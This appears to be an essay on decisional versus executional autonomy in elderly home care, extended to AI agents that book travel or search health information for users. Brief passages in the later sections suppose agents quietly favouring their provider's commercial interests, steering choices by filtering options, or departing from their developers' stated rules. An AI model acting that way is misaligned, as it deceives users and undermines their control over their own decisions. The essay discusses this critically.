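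The best reply begins with habits, some of which a good assistant can preserve. One who stays long enough to learn that the woman's left stocking goes on first will do it that way without being told, so her morning keeps its order even though she no longer carries it out herself. For the rest, a supporter can say that the claim concerns only decisional autonomy, and that losing a familiar activity, though serious, is an executional loss. Agich leaves room for this reply, since he offers his framework as a complement to the liberal view and keeps that view's central commitments. His objection still affects how much the claim matters, because a person could keep all her decisions and lose most of what filled her day, and a care home that reported only on her decisions would miss that loss.

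Relying on habit is also risky, because other people can interpret a habit without asking. Staff who know that a resident always has leek soup on Fridays may stop offering her anything else. When she says "not leeks again", she needs them to treat it as an instruction, not as her acting out of character. Explicit decisions may fill a small part of the day, but they let a person break with her routine.

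### Planning as mental work

To make soup, somebody has to notice that there are no leeks, get to the shop before it shuts and start the stock in time. The woman with rheumatism can plan all of this herself and send the assistant out at eleven, but some people can't. In 2009 the geriatrician Aanand Naik and three co-authors proposed the term executive autonomy for the ability to plan, sequence and carry out the tasks that a decision requires. They were writing about patients with several chronic conditions, who have to manage most of their treatment themselves. They thought clinicians had focused almost entirely on whether such patients could make decisions, even though treatment often fails after the decision because of functional, educational or cognitive barriers. A patient may explain his medicines clearly to his doctor and intend to take them, but fail to do so at home.

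In *Autonomies in Interaction*, Ion Arrieta Valero distinguishes executive autonomy from functional autonomy, which is the ability to do things with one's body. His example of functional autonomy is getting dressed without help, and his example of executive autonomy is sticking to a decision to give up smoking. A person can have either without the other.

Planning is mental work, but it is part of carrying out a decision. This is a problem for the argument for control, which gives the mental work to the person and the physical work to the assistant. After a stroke, a man with good hands may be able to say that he wants soup but be unable to plan the steps for making it. If his assistant waits for instructions, he goes hungry, but if the assistant plans the steps for him, the assistant makes many of the choices that the woman with rheumatism makes for herself.

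Writers on executive autonomy have not always classified planning the same way. *Clinical and Ethical Implications of Impaired Executive Control Functions for Patient Autonomy* (Workman, McCullough and colleagues, 2000) cites Collopy but renames his second kind of autonomy "physical autonomy", a label that hardly suits planning. It treats decisional autonomy as having three components: understanding what one is agreeing to, voluntariness (freedom from coercion and controlling manipulation), and intentionality (acting in accordance with a plan). This places planning within decisional autonomy. Nine years later, two of the group, McCullough and Kunik, were among the four who proposed the separate executive component. If planning is part of deciding, the man who wants soup has impaired decisional autonomy, and the claim about assistance does not apply to him. If planning is part of execution,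 his decisional autonomy may be intact, but he needs much more from an assistant than physical help.

In 2009, Naik and his co-authors proposed that clinicians assessing capacity also check whether a patient can carry out the plan he has agreed to. The usual assessment covers four abilities that a patient can show in conversation: understanding the relevant information, appreciating how it applies to oneself, reasoning with it, and expressing a choice. Psychiatric Times' *Rights and Risks in Geriatric Capacity Assessment* (2025) still sets out the same four. Naik, Lai and colleagues (2008) had already described Articulate → Demonstrate, a screening method for suspected self-neglect that tests whether a person can both make and carry out decisions about personal needs, health and safety. As the name suggests, the person explains a task before demonstrating it. For example, a man might explain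 when he takes each of his tablets and then sort a week's supply into a pill box.

The second step is added because what people say can mislead. Workman and colleagues report that people with impaired executive functions often do well on standard cognitive tests and cope in a structured setting, such as a ward, where other people do the planning. Arrieta Valero recommends adding tests of executive function to the capacity interview, including a bedside battery that takes about ten minutes.

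The evidence for these tests is suggestive but thin. A practice brief from NAPSA (2022), the American association for adult protective services, recommends measuring executive function, which seemed particularly relevant to whether clients could look after themselves. But these were only the clients whom the services had referred to psychiatrists because someone already doubted their capacity. The assessments took about 90 minutes and included only two practical tasks. Naik, Teal and colleagues (2008), in *Conceptual Challenges and Practical Approaches to Screening Capacity for Self-Care and Protection*, wrote that few tools existed for use outside health care and that none had been validated for self-neglect. Workman and colleagues also warn that test results do not perfectly match how people decide in real life.

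Supporters of the argument for control should concede that it also requires the person to be able to plan, or someone to plan for her towards aims she has set. An assistant can propose the steps for the man to approve, and he can still refuse leeks. But this gives the assistant part of the decision, so the man has less control than the woman with rheumatism.

The supporter can also object that the tests may confuse physical ability with planning. Suppose a clinician asks the woman with rheumatism to demonstrate how she manages her tablets, and she explains the schedule perfectly but cannot open the pill box. The clinician might record this as a failure to implement her decisions, even though her difficulty is with her fingers and not her planning. A fair test would let her tell someone else which tablet goes where.

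### Wants that form in company

The objections so far have taken the woman's wish for soup as given. Philosophers who hold a relational view of autonomy ask how she came to have it. Arrieta Valero traces this view to feminist debates. In the 1970s feminists praised autonomy as an ideal that could free women, in the 1980s others attacked it for picturing people as self-sufficient atoms, and in the 1990s some took it up again in a form that treats people as socially embedded. *Beyond individualism* (Dove, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) summarises the relational position as the view that people's relations to others always help to shape their identities, needs and interests. *Relational autonomy in end-of-life care ethics* adds that, on this view, people have no direct knowledge of their own preferences and work out what they value through continuing contact with others.

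An assistant is one of those others, and for someone who needs several hours of help a day, perhaps the one she sees most. Suppose the woman loves garlic soup and her assistant hates the smell. He never complains, but he opens a window, and she notices and asks for garlic a little less often. He starts asking "Tomato or leek?" After a year she says, truthfully, that she prefers leek. He has followed every instruction and she has never been afraid to give one, so all the safeguards from the argument for control are in place, but his dislike has still partly shaped what she asks for. Such influence can also be welcome. Another assistant might cook her a dish she had never heard of, and she might then ask for it every week.

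*A review of contemporary autonomy* objects to the whole division between one party who chooses and another who executes. It criticises consumerist medicine, in which the patient picks services and the clinician carries out the preference, because patients may be left alone with choices they cannot adequately process. It instead describes autonomy in illness as "supported agency". The criticism is stronger for a choice of cancer treatment than for an everyday choice such as soup, and independent-living campaigners wanted assistants precisely because they were tired of professional guidance. But some people, such as a woman who lives alone, may well like a second opinion even on which cardigan to wear.

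Supporters have a good answer to the general form of the objection, which is that everyone's wants are shaped by other people. A married woman's taste in soup may owe a great deal to her husband, but nobody concludes that she does not decide what to cook. Relational theorists mostly want a better account of autonomy and do not deny that people have it. According to *Some Unresolved Ethical Challenges in Healthcare Decision-Making*, people gain their values and their ability to make decisions through relationships, which can foster autonomy as well as undermine it. So an assistant's influence on a wish does not settle whose wish it is.

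Deciding which influences should worry anyone is harder. *Conceptualizing autonomy in the context of chronic physical illness* (2008) treats autonomy as a match between the life a person wants and the life she has. When illness upsets the match, she can restore it by widening her opportunities or by changing what she wants. Changing her wants is suspect if she has not done it carefully, or if other people could have made it unnecessary by reorganising her surroundings. If a woman used to get up at five and now wants to stay in bed until the agency's first visit, her wishes match her life perfectly, but the match would count for more if anyone had ever offered her an earlier visit. In the garlic case, an extractor fan might have made the adjustment unnecessary.

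One could interview the woman when the assistant is out, or give her a different assistant for a month and see what she asks for. If she goes back to garlic, that shows her wants vary with her company, but not that garlic is her authentic preference, because the second assistant is company too.

*Supported Decision Making With People at the Margins of Autonomy* proposes an alternative to guardianship for people whose impairments are dynamic, drawing on the social model of disability and relational accounts of autonomy. The person and her supporter identify the areas in which she wants support, then the kinds of support, and then make a formal agreement. The woman with rheumatism does not need a guardian, but she could use the same method. She might agree with her assistant that he will give his opinion on clothes and ask open questions about food. The agreement would give her some say over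 how he continues to shape her tastes, though it would not reveal which ones he has already shaped.

### Two parts, three or five

Naik and his co-authors divided patient autonomy into two components. In *Autonomy and Chronic Illness: Not Two Components But Many*, Scanlan and Kerridge (2009) instead distinguish autonomy of thought, will and action. The patients whom Naik's group describe took part in drawing up their own treatment plans, so on this account they had autonomy of thought and will but lacked autonomy of action. Scanlan and Kerridge note that earlier bioethicists had already made action part of the concept. They also argue that the two-part model puts too much weight on rationality, and that it draws on neurobiology while omitting the social and relational side of illness. A man might miss his tablets every weekend because of frontal lobe damage, or because the daughter who helps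 him comes only on weekdays.

Arrieta Valero's 2019 paper extends the list to five dimensions. The examples in the last column are from the soup case.

| Dimension | What it covers | The woman with rheumatism |
|---|---|---|
| Decisional | Deliberating and choosing freely among suitable options | She chooses leek soup over tomato |
| Executive | Planning the steps of a decision and keeping to it over time | She has the leeks bought by Friday and sticks to less salt |
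| Functional | Doing the basic tasks that most people can do | She cannot chop leeks or lift the pan |
| Informative | Controlling who has access to private information | She minds who hears about the tablets beside the stove |
| Narrative | Giving an account of her life and situation that others can follow and accept | She explains to a new assistant why she makes soup for six on Sundays |

The informative row covers a loss that the distinction between deciding and doing leaves out. To have her soup made, the woman has to let somebody into her kitchen, where he sees her letters, her medicines and the state of her fridge. Even if he follows every instruction perfectly, she has less control over what other people know about her than when she cooked alone. Help with one dimension of autonomy can therefore reduce another.

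Arrieta Valero thinks a person can lack one dimension of autonomy without lacking the others. Some patients have little functional autonomy but full decisional autonomy, which restates the claim about assistance. But he compares the dimensions to a net in which one falling element can drag down others. For a person with tetraplegia who lacks the resources to lead her life, many questions about what she decides no longer matter much. Narrative and decisional autonomy are also linked. Some psychiatric patients with a distorted account of their own lives can still make fairly simple decisions about treatment, but he thinks complex decisions require an account that broadly matches reality. Severe mental impairment damages all five dimensions.

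A defender of the two-part distinction can accept the table, because the number of useful parts depends on what someone wants to find out. Arrieta Valero wants to know what kind of help a patient needs, and each dimension points to a different kind. Two terms are enough for the narrower question of whether a decision is still the woman's own when somebody else carries it out, as long as nobody forgets the planning between deciding and doing. There is also reason to be cautious about adding components, since each is another thing a person can turn out to lack.

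### Whether the ability to act should count

Many philosophers base the duty not to interfere with people on their autonomy. The philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer reports that much recent work equates autonomy with being able and free to act as "primary judge and executor" of one's own life, and uses it to explain why others need a person's consent. The woman with rheumatism is still the judge of her life, but if "executor" means someone who does things herself, she fits only part of this description. Her protection from interference then looks weaker than when she could use her hands.

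*What deserves our respect?* (2019) uses this worry to argue against the newer accounts of autonomy, warning that applying them in the clinic could support disrespectful attitudes towards patients with chronic conditions, or undue interference with them. The danger comes from the role of capacity in medical ethics. On the standard view, which Schwan questions in *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, concerns about a patient's autonomy arise if and only if she has capacity. If clinicians test planning as well as deciding, fewer patients will count as having it.

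Workman and colleagues came close to this conclusion. On their account, respect for a competent patient's refusal assumes that the patient can fend for herself and carry out an alternative plan. Impaired planning undermines that assumption. When the treatment team thinks that such a patient's wishes go against his health interests, they argue, his refusal "need not always ethically override the team's judgment". They defend the transfer of a 74-year-old man to a nursing home on this ground, although he had strongly disagreed with it. But the woman with rheumatism cannot fend for herself either. Her refusal of a nursing home should surely stand, and the reason is that somebody can help her to live at home. A clinician would have to ask whether somebody could do the same for a person who has difficulty planning.

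The psoriasis figures in *Autonomies in Interaction* give another reason to doubt that people should have to show they can plan before their decisions are respected. In Spain, an estimated 85 per cent of patients with mild to moderate psoriasis do not properly follow the treatment they have agreed to. Some find the creams unpleasant or the instructions confusing, and some presumably do not get round to it. Arrieta Valero notes that Aristotle discussed weakness of will without treating it as a disease, and he uses the term "executive diversity" because there seems to be no rule for what counts as normal. Many people whom nobody would think of overruling would fail a test of whether they carry out their plans.

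*What deserves our respect?* proposes replacing respect for autonomy with a Kantian respect for persons. Clinicians would respect every patient's decisions, behaviour, emotions and way of life, whatever an assessment found about the patient's ability to decide or act. The woman with rheumatism and the man who cannot plan his lunch would no longer have to prove anything to deserve respect.

Naik and his colleagues would have reason to resist, because they were concerned with old people who say sensible things about food and medicine and then neglect themselves. They describe this self-neglect as the most common problem that adult protective services face. Someone who simply respects such a person's claim to be managing may leave them to go hungry. Workman and colleagues add that some patients with executive impairments respond almost automatically to cues. A clinician can lead such a patient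 to "accept" a care plan that the patient appears to have chosen. Taking the patient's words at face value then means doing what the clinician wanted.

The disagreement is smaller if the test of planning only guides what help to offer. Stiff fingers are a reason to offer help with buttons, and a failure to plan meals is a reason to offer help with planning them. Arrieta Valero uses the assessment to find a patient's limitations and make up for them with clinical, family and social support. Besides his test score, anyone who wants to override the man's refusal has to show that he is in serious danger and that help at home has failed or is not available. For another patient with impaired planning, Workman and colleagues suggested an ethically sound alternative to simply sending him home: a time-limited trial at home, with regular visits, that would end if he could not manage.

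## How the distinction applies when an AI agent does the task

An AI agent could now do some of the planning for the man who wants soup but cannot plan the steps. It can find a recipe, order the leeks and remind him when to start the stock. Jiaxin An's position paper *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) discusses AI agents that help older people with things like meals, medicines and health questions. It connects these agents with care ethics only briefly, and it cites Collopy's 1988 paper once, in a table of what different disciplines mean by autonomy.

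The table lists Collopy under feminism, beside the words "relational autonomy". According to the entry, an agent who does not act independently can still exercise autonomy by delegating tasks to others who can execute the agent's decision. "Agent" here means a human being, although it means software almost everywhere else in the paper. The label is a little odd, since Collopy's six polarities do not depend on feminist theory. It may come from a review by Miso Kim, which An's table condenses. The label also blurs two questions, because relational theorists ask how the woman with rheumatism came to want leek soup, whereas the entry concerns what happens after she asks for it.

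An also adapts Kim's four dimensions of autonomy to software. One of these, capacity for action, is the ability to use available resources to reach one's own goals. Collopy and Cardol left open whether help restores a person's executional autonomy or only makes up for its loss, and Kim's wording suggests that help restores it. If an assistant or a program counts as an available resource, the woman regains her capacity for action at half past eight each morning.

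The older people in the studies that An cites cared about control over the software. Many preferred agents that only respond to requests. Some liked exercise reminders but insisted on being able to turn them off, and some wanted to oversee what the software told their doctors. One participant said, "I'd like agents to tell whoever that I'm a happy person." That wish is closer to the woman's concern about who hears of the tablets beside her stove, and it involves neither making a decision about a task nor carrying one out.

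### Deciding without doing

Research on human-computer interaction has discussed deciding and doing for decades. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (2023), Bennett, Metatla and colleagues searched one conference and five journals and found 161 papers on human agency or autonomy from 1990 to 2022. They coded 122 as concerned with execution, meaning a person's own involvement in carrying something out, and 99 as concerned with decision. Some papers counted as both, while 36 focused on decision with little or no attention to execution.

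These counts show what researchers wrote about, not what they found. "Execution" is also broad here and includes experiments on whether people feel that they caused an event by pressing a button. Only 58 of the papers defined autonomy or agency explicitly. One paper, by Güldenpfennig and colleagues on people with multiple sclerosis, did separate decisional from executional autonomy. Bennett and colleagues quote its criticism that the liberal-individualist account overemphasises physical independence. Cardol and colleagues had made a very similar point about rehabilitation.

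Several of the reviewed papers linked deciding without doing to reduced agency. Studies of supported living suggested that people kept more of their agency and sense of self when they did everyday things themselves. Studies of supported communication and intelligent technologies associated no longer doing things oneself with less flexibility and adaptation. If these findings hold generally, a helper who follows every instruction may still leave the person with less agency and flexibility than before.

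Two papers examined multiplayer games in which one player gave directions and another acted. Gonçalves and colleagues wanted to keep the acting player from feeling that they were merely carrying out someone else's orders. But the players who gave the orders "would like to have more agency in the action", for example by shooting monsters or rescuing people. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues wrote that their game transferred agency to the player who made the decisions, and that it also increased the acting player's agency by letting them visibly affect the game world. Bennett and colleagues found both papers ambiguous about how the split affected agency.

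The games are weak evidence against the claim about assistance. A player who gives orders but would rather shoot monsters has missed some of the fun, yet may have made every decision the game offered. Few people want to type in their card number the way that player wants to shoot. The finding about flexibility is more troubling because it concerns the quality of the decisions. A user who never sees the web pages an agent is working through may have less information to decide with, like the woman when she cannot taste the stock.

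### One booking in seven stages

An borrows Donald Norman's 1986 list of seven stages that people go through when they use a computer. They establish a goal, form an intention, specify a plan and execute it. Then they perceive what the system has done, interpret it and evaluate the outcome against the goal.

Suppose the woman with rheumatism has a nephew who wants to be at her seventy-fifth birthday lunch on Saturday. He has no trouble with his hands. On Tuesday he tells an AI agent to book him a train for Friday evening and two nights in a hotel near the station, for no more than £250 in total.

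| Stage | In the booking | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To be at the lunch on Saturday | The nephew, who may not have mentioned the lunch |
| Intention | A train on Friday evening and two nights in a hotel, for up to £250 | The nephew, though "evening" and "near" leave some room |
| Plan | Which sites to search, which train and hotel to take, and whether to save £23 with a fare that he cannot change | The agent |
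| Execution | Filling in the forms and paying | The agent, perhaps after an approval prompt |
| Perceiving | Reading the page that appears after payment | The agent |
| Interpreting | Working out whether "request received" means that he has a room | The agent |
| Evaluating | Judging whether the trip suits him | The nephew, from the agent's summary |

An assistant who puts on the woman's stockings takes over little more than the execution. The woman has already planned the order, and she feels a wrinkle at her heel as the stocking goes on and asks the assistant to smooth it. The nephew has handed the agent four stages, including the one that contains most of the choices. He may not care which site the agent searches, but he will care which fare it chose if his aunt moves the lunch to Sunday.

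Planning complicates the two-part distinction here, as it did in the case of the man who wants soup. To someone designing the agent, picking a hotel is a step in carrying out the instruction, but to the nephew it may be the main decision. If he had told the agent about the lunch, it might have found that a Saturday morning train would get him there in time and save him a night's hotel bill. By giving only the intention, he unknowingly ruled out this option.

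The stages also repeat, as they did when the woman seasoned her soup by tasting it. An agent can repeat them many times in one booking, and the nephew learns only the final result. If the first hotel is full, the agent tries another, and if that takes the total to £262, it looks for an earlier train.

In its *Release notes*, OpenAI warns users that approving a purchase does not by itself confirm the order and tells them to check the merchant's confirmation after checkout. The nephew may therefore press "approve" and wrongly assume that his decision has taken effect. If he checks the confirmation, he takes back some of the perceiving and interpreting from the agent.

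An also describes three kinds of agent that Michael Lewis distinguished in 1998 by the stages they automate. The nephew's agent is close to what Lewis called a semi-autonomous agent, such as a price-comparison system, which leaves the user to form only the goal and the intention. Lewis thought that users of such agents need a detailed understanding of the system and a way to monitor it. A filter agent, such as one that sorts email by importance, takes over perceiving, interpreting and evaluating.

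An adaptive agent learns from what the user did before and takes over the intention as well as the plan and the execution. If the nephew has visited his aunt on the same weekend for five years, the agent may book the train before he asks. This is rather like the assistant who knows that the left stocking goes on first. But the woman can correct a stocking in a few seconds, while the nephew may have to pay for a ticket he did not want.

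### Where the user stops deciding

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the user's role. From most involved to least, the five roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. It treats this as a design decision separate from ability, since a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each action.

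As an operator, the nephew plans the trip himself. He opens the train company's site, and the agent offers to compare fares or summarise hotel reviews. It doesn't act until he asks it to or approves a suggestion, and it avoids choices that depend on his preferences. As a collaborator, he receives a draft plan that he can edit. He might choose the hotel himself and leave the train to the agent, and he can take over the agent's work at any point. As a consultant, he leaves most of the planning and execution to the agent, which asks for his preferences as it goes. He can pause it and request changes, but he may not be able to take over directly.

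The agent contacts an approver only when it needs something, such as a password, help getting past an obstacle, or permission for a consequential step. An observer can read a log of the agent's actions and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of agents at the observer level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as a closed test environment.

A user who moves from the role of consultant to that of approver mostly stops making choices. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent may ask a consultant what he wants from the report. It tells an approver that the report will be a casual document in bullet points and asks him to confirm, offering other formats only if he refuses. In the train booking, a consultant can say that he hates changing trains before the agent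 picks one, whereas an approver sees the train the agent has picked and has to notice for himself that it involves a change.

The power to refuse still matters, as it did for the tenant who had to sign the typed letter, but its value depends on whether the person checks what they are approving. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", since users who have lost interest may approve things they did not intend. They also ask how an agent can tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. For example, booking a fare that the nephew cannot change might seem consequential only to him.

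These roles describe how involved the user is while the agent works, which is not quite the same as how much he decides. Suppose the nephew asks for the direct 18:30 train on a flexible fare, names his hotel and then only watches. He is an observer, but he has left the agent hardly anything to choose. If he instead tells it to arrange his weekend and answers three questions along the way, he is a consultant, yet the agent decides far more. His share of the decisions depends on both what he settled beforehand and what the agent asks him to decide.

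*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, distinguishes authority, which is the set of decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which is how independently it makes and carries them out. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want software teams to write down what people may delegate to an agent, under what authority, with what oversight and how control comes back to them. They complain that current practice buries these choices in prompts, tool descriptions and runtime policies. A user like the nephew would normally see none of these, so he might not know which decisions he has handed over.

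*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, and it leaves out very simple tasks. By this definition, using an agent for a complex task is more like the woman asking her daughter to choose her clothes than like telling an assistant which sleeve to start with.

People seem to want something in between. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI, each of whom judged nine of 45 possible tasks. Participants were more willing to delegate travel and communication than matters of physical or mental health. In written answers, they often wanted the AI to do a substantial part of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or final authority. Because the scenarios were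 imagined, the answers show little about what the same people would do with a real booking. "Final authority" is also ambiguous, since a consultant who chooses the hotel and an approver who only accepts it could both claim to have it.

The same paper's opening scene shows how easily the ambiguity arises. An invented user called Maya finds that her agent has drafted a reply to her landlord, rebooked her on a cheaper flight, flagged a forgotten subscription and proposed a recipe. She approves all four with a tap. She can still turn down the reply and the recipe, but the agent has apparently already changed her flight, so it is unclear what approving that change adds.

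*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what agents could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Others hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it. A woman who asks an assistant she knows to get her cardigan rarely has that problem.

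### What the developers' rules leave to the user

Lassiter and Bent also quote two large developers' definitions of an agent. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". Anthropic's definition lets the agent decide how the work is done, a decision that belonged to the woman under personal assistance.

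The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The October 2025 version tells the model to follow instructions from users and developers (the businesses and programmers who build products on the model), except in certain categories where it must refuse or give a safer answer. To deal with mistakes, the document asks the model to control side effects, stay within bounds, express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make their own decisions.

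The division between deciding and doing is clearest in OpenAI's guidance on vague instructions. According to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. OpenAI says that a model acting as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* lists no change to this arrangement.

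With the onion and the salt, the assistant was filling in details. The hard part is telling a detail from a decision. Control of side effects gives some guidance. Cancelling another of the nephew's reservations to stay under £250 would be a side effect by any ordinary reading. Picking a fare that he cannot change is harder to classify, because the fare is part of what he asked for.

Anthropic's equivalent document is the constitution for Claude. Anthropic says it generally prefers broad principles and good judgment to specific rules, because rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It keeps "hard constraints" for some high-stakes behaviour that Claude should never engage in. The Decoder quotes the constitution as asking Claude to "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". Under the constitution, Claude also weighs instructions from Anthropic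 and from "operators", the businesses that build on Anthropic's models.

An unofficial *Glossary* of the constitution explains autonomy as respect for people's right to make their own informed decisions about things within their life and purview. This is close to decisional autonomy in the sense of a right to decide. Another entry, "background desiderata", covers standards and preferences that a response should meet even though the user has not stated them and might not think to. For the nephew, these might include not arriving at two in the morning. An assistant who has cooked for the woman for a year also follows preferences she never stated, but he learned them from her, whereas an agent that has just met its user has to rely largely on what people in general want.

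Both companies let the user set the aim and the agent decide much of how to pursue it, and both reserve some matters for themselves. Their documents describe intended behaviour, and an agent may act differently, just as a home care worker may pull off a client's blankets even though the agency has an excellent policy on choice.

### Assistant and agent compared

The woman with rheumatism needs her assistant because she cannot fasten a button, while the nephew could book his own train in half an hour. The claim about assistance was a response to people who took her stiff hands as a sign that she could not run her life, and nobody is likely to draw that conclusion about him. His case raises the question of whether he has given away more than he meant to. If the agent keeps choosing badly, he can do the booking himself, whereas the woman cannot manage without an assistant.

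This difference does not hold for every user. Some people use agents for tasks they cannot do, such as writing a program, like the driver who asks a mechanic to find the fault. An's older users may have both problems at once, because failing eyesight makes a booking site hard to read and they have too little experience to know a fair price. Ability can also fade, and Feng and colleagues mention deskilling among the slower harms of agents. They suggest the operator's and collaborator's roles for people who want to learn or keep a skill.

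A second difference is speed. The woman sees the brown trousers in the assistant's hands and has a few seconds to object. An agent may have compared forty hotels and paid for one before the nephew has finished reading its first message. A human helper works slowly enough for the other person to intervene, but software has to be designed to pause. An approval prompt creates such a pause, and an experimental agent called Morae goes further by pausing when it comes to a choice. Pauses take up the user's time, however, as the questions about the soup did.

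Like home care agencies, the makers of AI agents set limits that the user did not choose. António's workers could not take him out, and an agent will refuse some requests whatever its user says. Other companies may add further limits. A travel company that builds an agent on another company's model can add its own instructions, and OpenAI warns in its release notes that some websites may not support purchases made by agents. The law scholar Yuval Shany sees a further parallel. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, he reads Anthropic's constitution as generally giving the company's own interests precedence over those of users and operators.

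But the agency mainly limited when help came, who gave it and what tasks they did, and those limits made the woman miss her bus. An agent has no round of visits to complete and can start at five in the morning. It does not get impatient when the nephew changes his mind for the fourth time, so he has no reason to keep his complaints to himself. He can usually switch to another company's agent easily, although it may have similar limits. John, the partially sighted father who would ideally have had a machine do his assistants' job, might like much of this.

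He would also lose some flexibility, because Maria and Ana could see that a rule suited António badly and bend it a little. The companies' rules leave room for judgment, but the user cannot appeal to a worker's sympathy. He also has less idea whose interests a recommendation serves. Wheeler and colleagues point out that a competent agent might still favour its provider's commercial goals. OpenAI commits to optimising for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but the nephew cannot easily check why one hotel came first.

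The two cases differ most in what the user knows about the options. The woman can look in her own wardrobe, so if the assistant holds up two cardigans, she knows there is a third. The nephew sees only the three hotels the agent shows him and may not know what it left out. He still has the right and the mental capacity to choose, and the agent will book whichever hotel he picks, so by Cardol and colleagues' definition he decides without external restraint. But the agent had already made most of the decision by choosing which hotels to list.

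An's table of levels of autonomy in a search for health information shows how this can happen gradually. At the lowest level, the older person names the sources and the software passes on the top results. At higher levels, the software picks sources based on past searches, combines what it finds and highlights what it predicts will matter to her. She still makes the final decision about her health, but on evidence the software has selected. A human assistant can also narrow the choices, as the one who asked "Tomato or leek?" did, but the woman he was helping could see the garlic in the kitchen, even though he hadn't offered it.

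The nephew can ask the agent which hotels it rejected and why, which helps, but the answer comes from the same agent that made the list. He can also check a booking site himself in ten minutes, but only because he could have done the task without the agent. A user with failing eyesight who relies on the agent to read the page can't check this way unless she asks another person or a second agent. The claim that the decisions remain the user's is therefore least secure for the people who most need the agent, and these are the people it was meant to protect in long-term care.

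## Case reports from home care and hospital discharge

A decision to stay in one's own home depends on other people acting on it for months or years, so it is a harder test of the claim about assistance than the choice of a cardigan. Maitland describes two women who want to stay in their homes. Mrs White is 83 and gets help from an agency, while Mrs Moran is 88 and gets help from her children. Maitland treats both women as mentally able to decide. She took Mrs White's case from a chapter that Collopy published in 1995, seven years after his six polarities.

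### Mrs White stays where she is

Mrs White is a widow who lives alone with two cats in a small apartment full of old furniture, newspapers and her late husband's books. She has one fan for the summer. She broke her hip on the sidewalk a year ago, and since then an aide has helped her for 15 hours a week and a nurse has visited every month. About once a week she walks to the grocery store at the end of her block, in a neighbourhood that is no longer very safe. The nurse has suggested more hours of help and mentioned assisted living. Mrs White refuses both because she values her privacy and intends to stay in her apartment until she dies.

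Mrs White made these decisions herself, and both have taken effect so far, partly because she can refuse something without anyone's help. But she needs help to stay at home. The aide finds her pleasant but worries about coming into the neighbourhood and is frustrated that Mrs White will not get rid of what the aide sees as junk. If the aide asks for another client and the agency cannot find a replacement, Mrs White may not be able to stay for long. The aide also has more power over the boxes than Mrs White does, since the aide could carry them down to the street and Mrs White probably could not carry them back.

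She also suspects that a nephew who visits occasionally is taking Mrs White's money. If he is, the helper who complains about the clutter may be the person best placed to protect Mrs White's control over her own affairs. But Mrs White may be giving him the money, so the obvious first step is to ask her.

Collopy thought that safety alone gives little guidance in such a case. He wanted people to judge the likely harm from "solid predictors", not from the worst they could imagine, and to weigh it against the old person's other goals and her willingness to bear the risk. For Mrs White, that means asking how likely she is to trip over the books, not whether somebody could. He also argued that pets, familiar things and the freedom to eat or bathe when she likes give her a psychological safety that a move could take away. But he warned that people who equate independence with avoiding a nursing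 home may end up "struggling on in the community with lean possibilities and limited options". Mrs White spends most of her week at the window with her cats, so she may have stayed in her home but lost much of what she used to do while living there.

### Mrs Moran agrees about the stairs

Mrs Moran has lived for more than 25 years in an upstairs apartment in a building without an elevator. She spent almost a week in hospital with congestive heart failure, and her therapists were confident that she could manage at home, apart from the stairs. At a family meeting, she told her children that the decision was hers. She said that some day she would go down for the mail, be unable to get back up and perhaps have a heart attack at the bottom. One son offered to buy her a condo in the building across the street, which has an elevator, but she refused. She reluctantly agreed to wear a medical alert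 button and to go downstairs only when one of her children was present.

Mrs Moran made the decision, but her children have to carry it out by turning up. The arrangement is bearable because there are six of them, most live nearby, and someone visits almost every day. If a woman whose only daughter lived two hours away made the same promise, she might hardly ever leave her apartment.

An assistant who helps with buttons lets a woman wear a cardigan that she could not put on alone, whereas Mrs Moran's children help with something that she could do alone, at some risk. Fetching her mail when they are there makes her safer, but she loses some executional autonomy and control over the timing.

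Maitland points out that the elevator building would have given Mrs Moran more physical independence, so she seems to have cared more about her home than about going out alone. Only her promise stops her from fetching her mail when no one is visiting. Maitland's account is good evidence of how a capable woman came to limit herself, but it ends with the agreement, so it doesn't show whether she kept to the limit.

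### Frailty mistaken for confusion

Mrs Moran's therapists had worked with her before they gave an opinion, but Maitland thinks hospital discharge often goes differently. Staff may consult a patient about all her treatment and then leave her out of the decision about where she will live. A doctor who may never have seen her out of bed says that home is unsafe, therapists with heavy caseloads rely on her chart, and her relatives learn that they have two days to choose a facility. These people may not think she is confused, but they treat a judgement about her mobility as if it settled where she should live.

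Professionals sometimes come to doubt a client's mental capacity. Collopy warned that people may mistake physical frailty for cognitive frailty, odd social behaviour for mental disorder, and occasional lapses for permanent incapacity. A case manager could easily count Mrs White's newspapers as odd behaviour. Maitland adds that clinicians most often question a patient's capacity when she disagrees with their recommendations. Mrs White would therefore be less likely to face an assessment if she agreed to assisted living, even though she would understand the offer no better.

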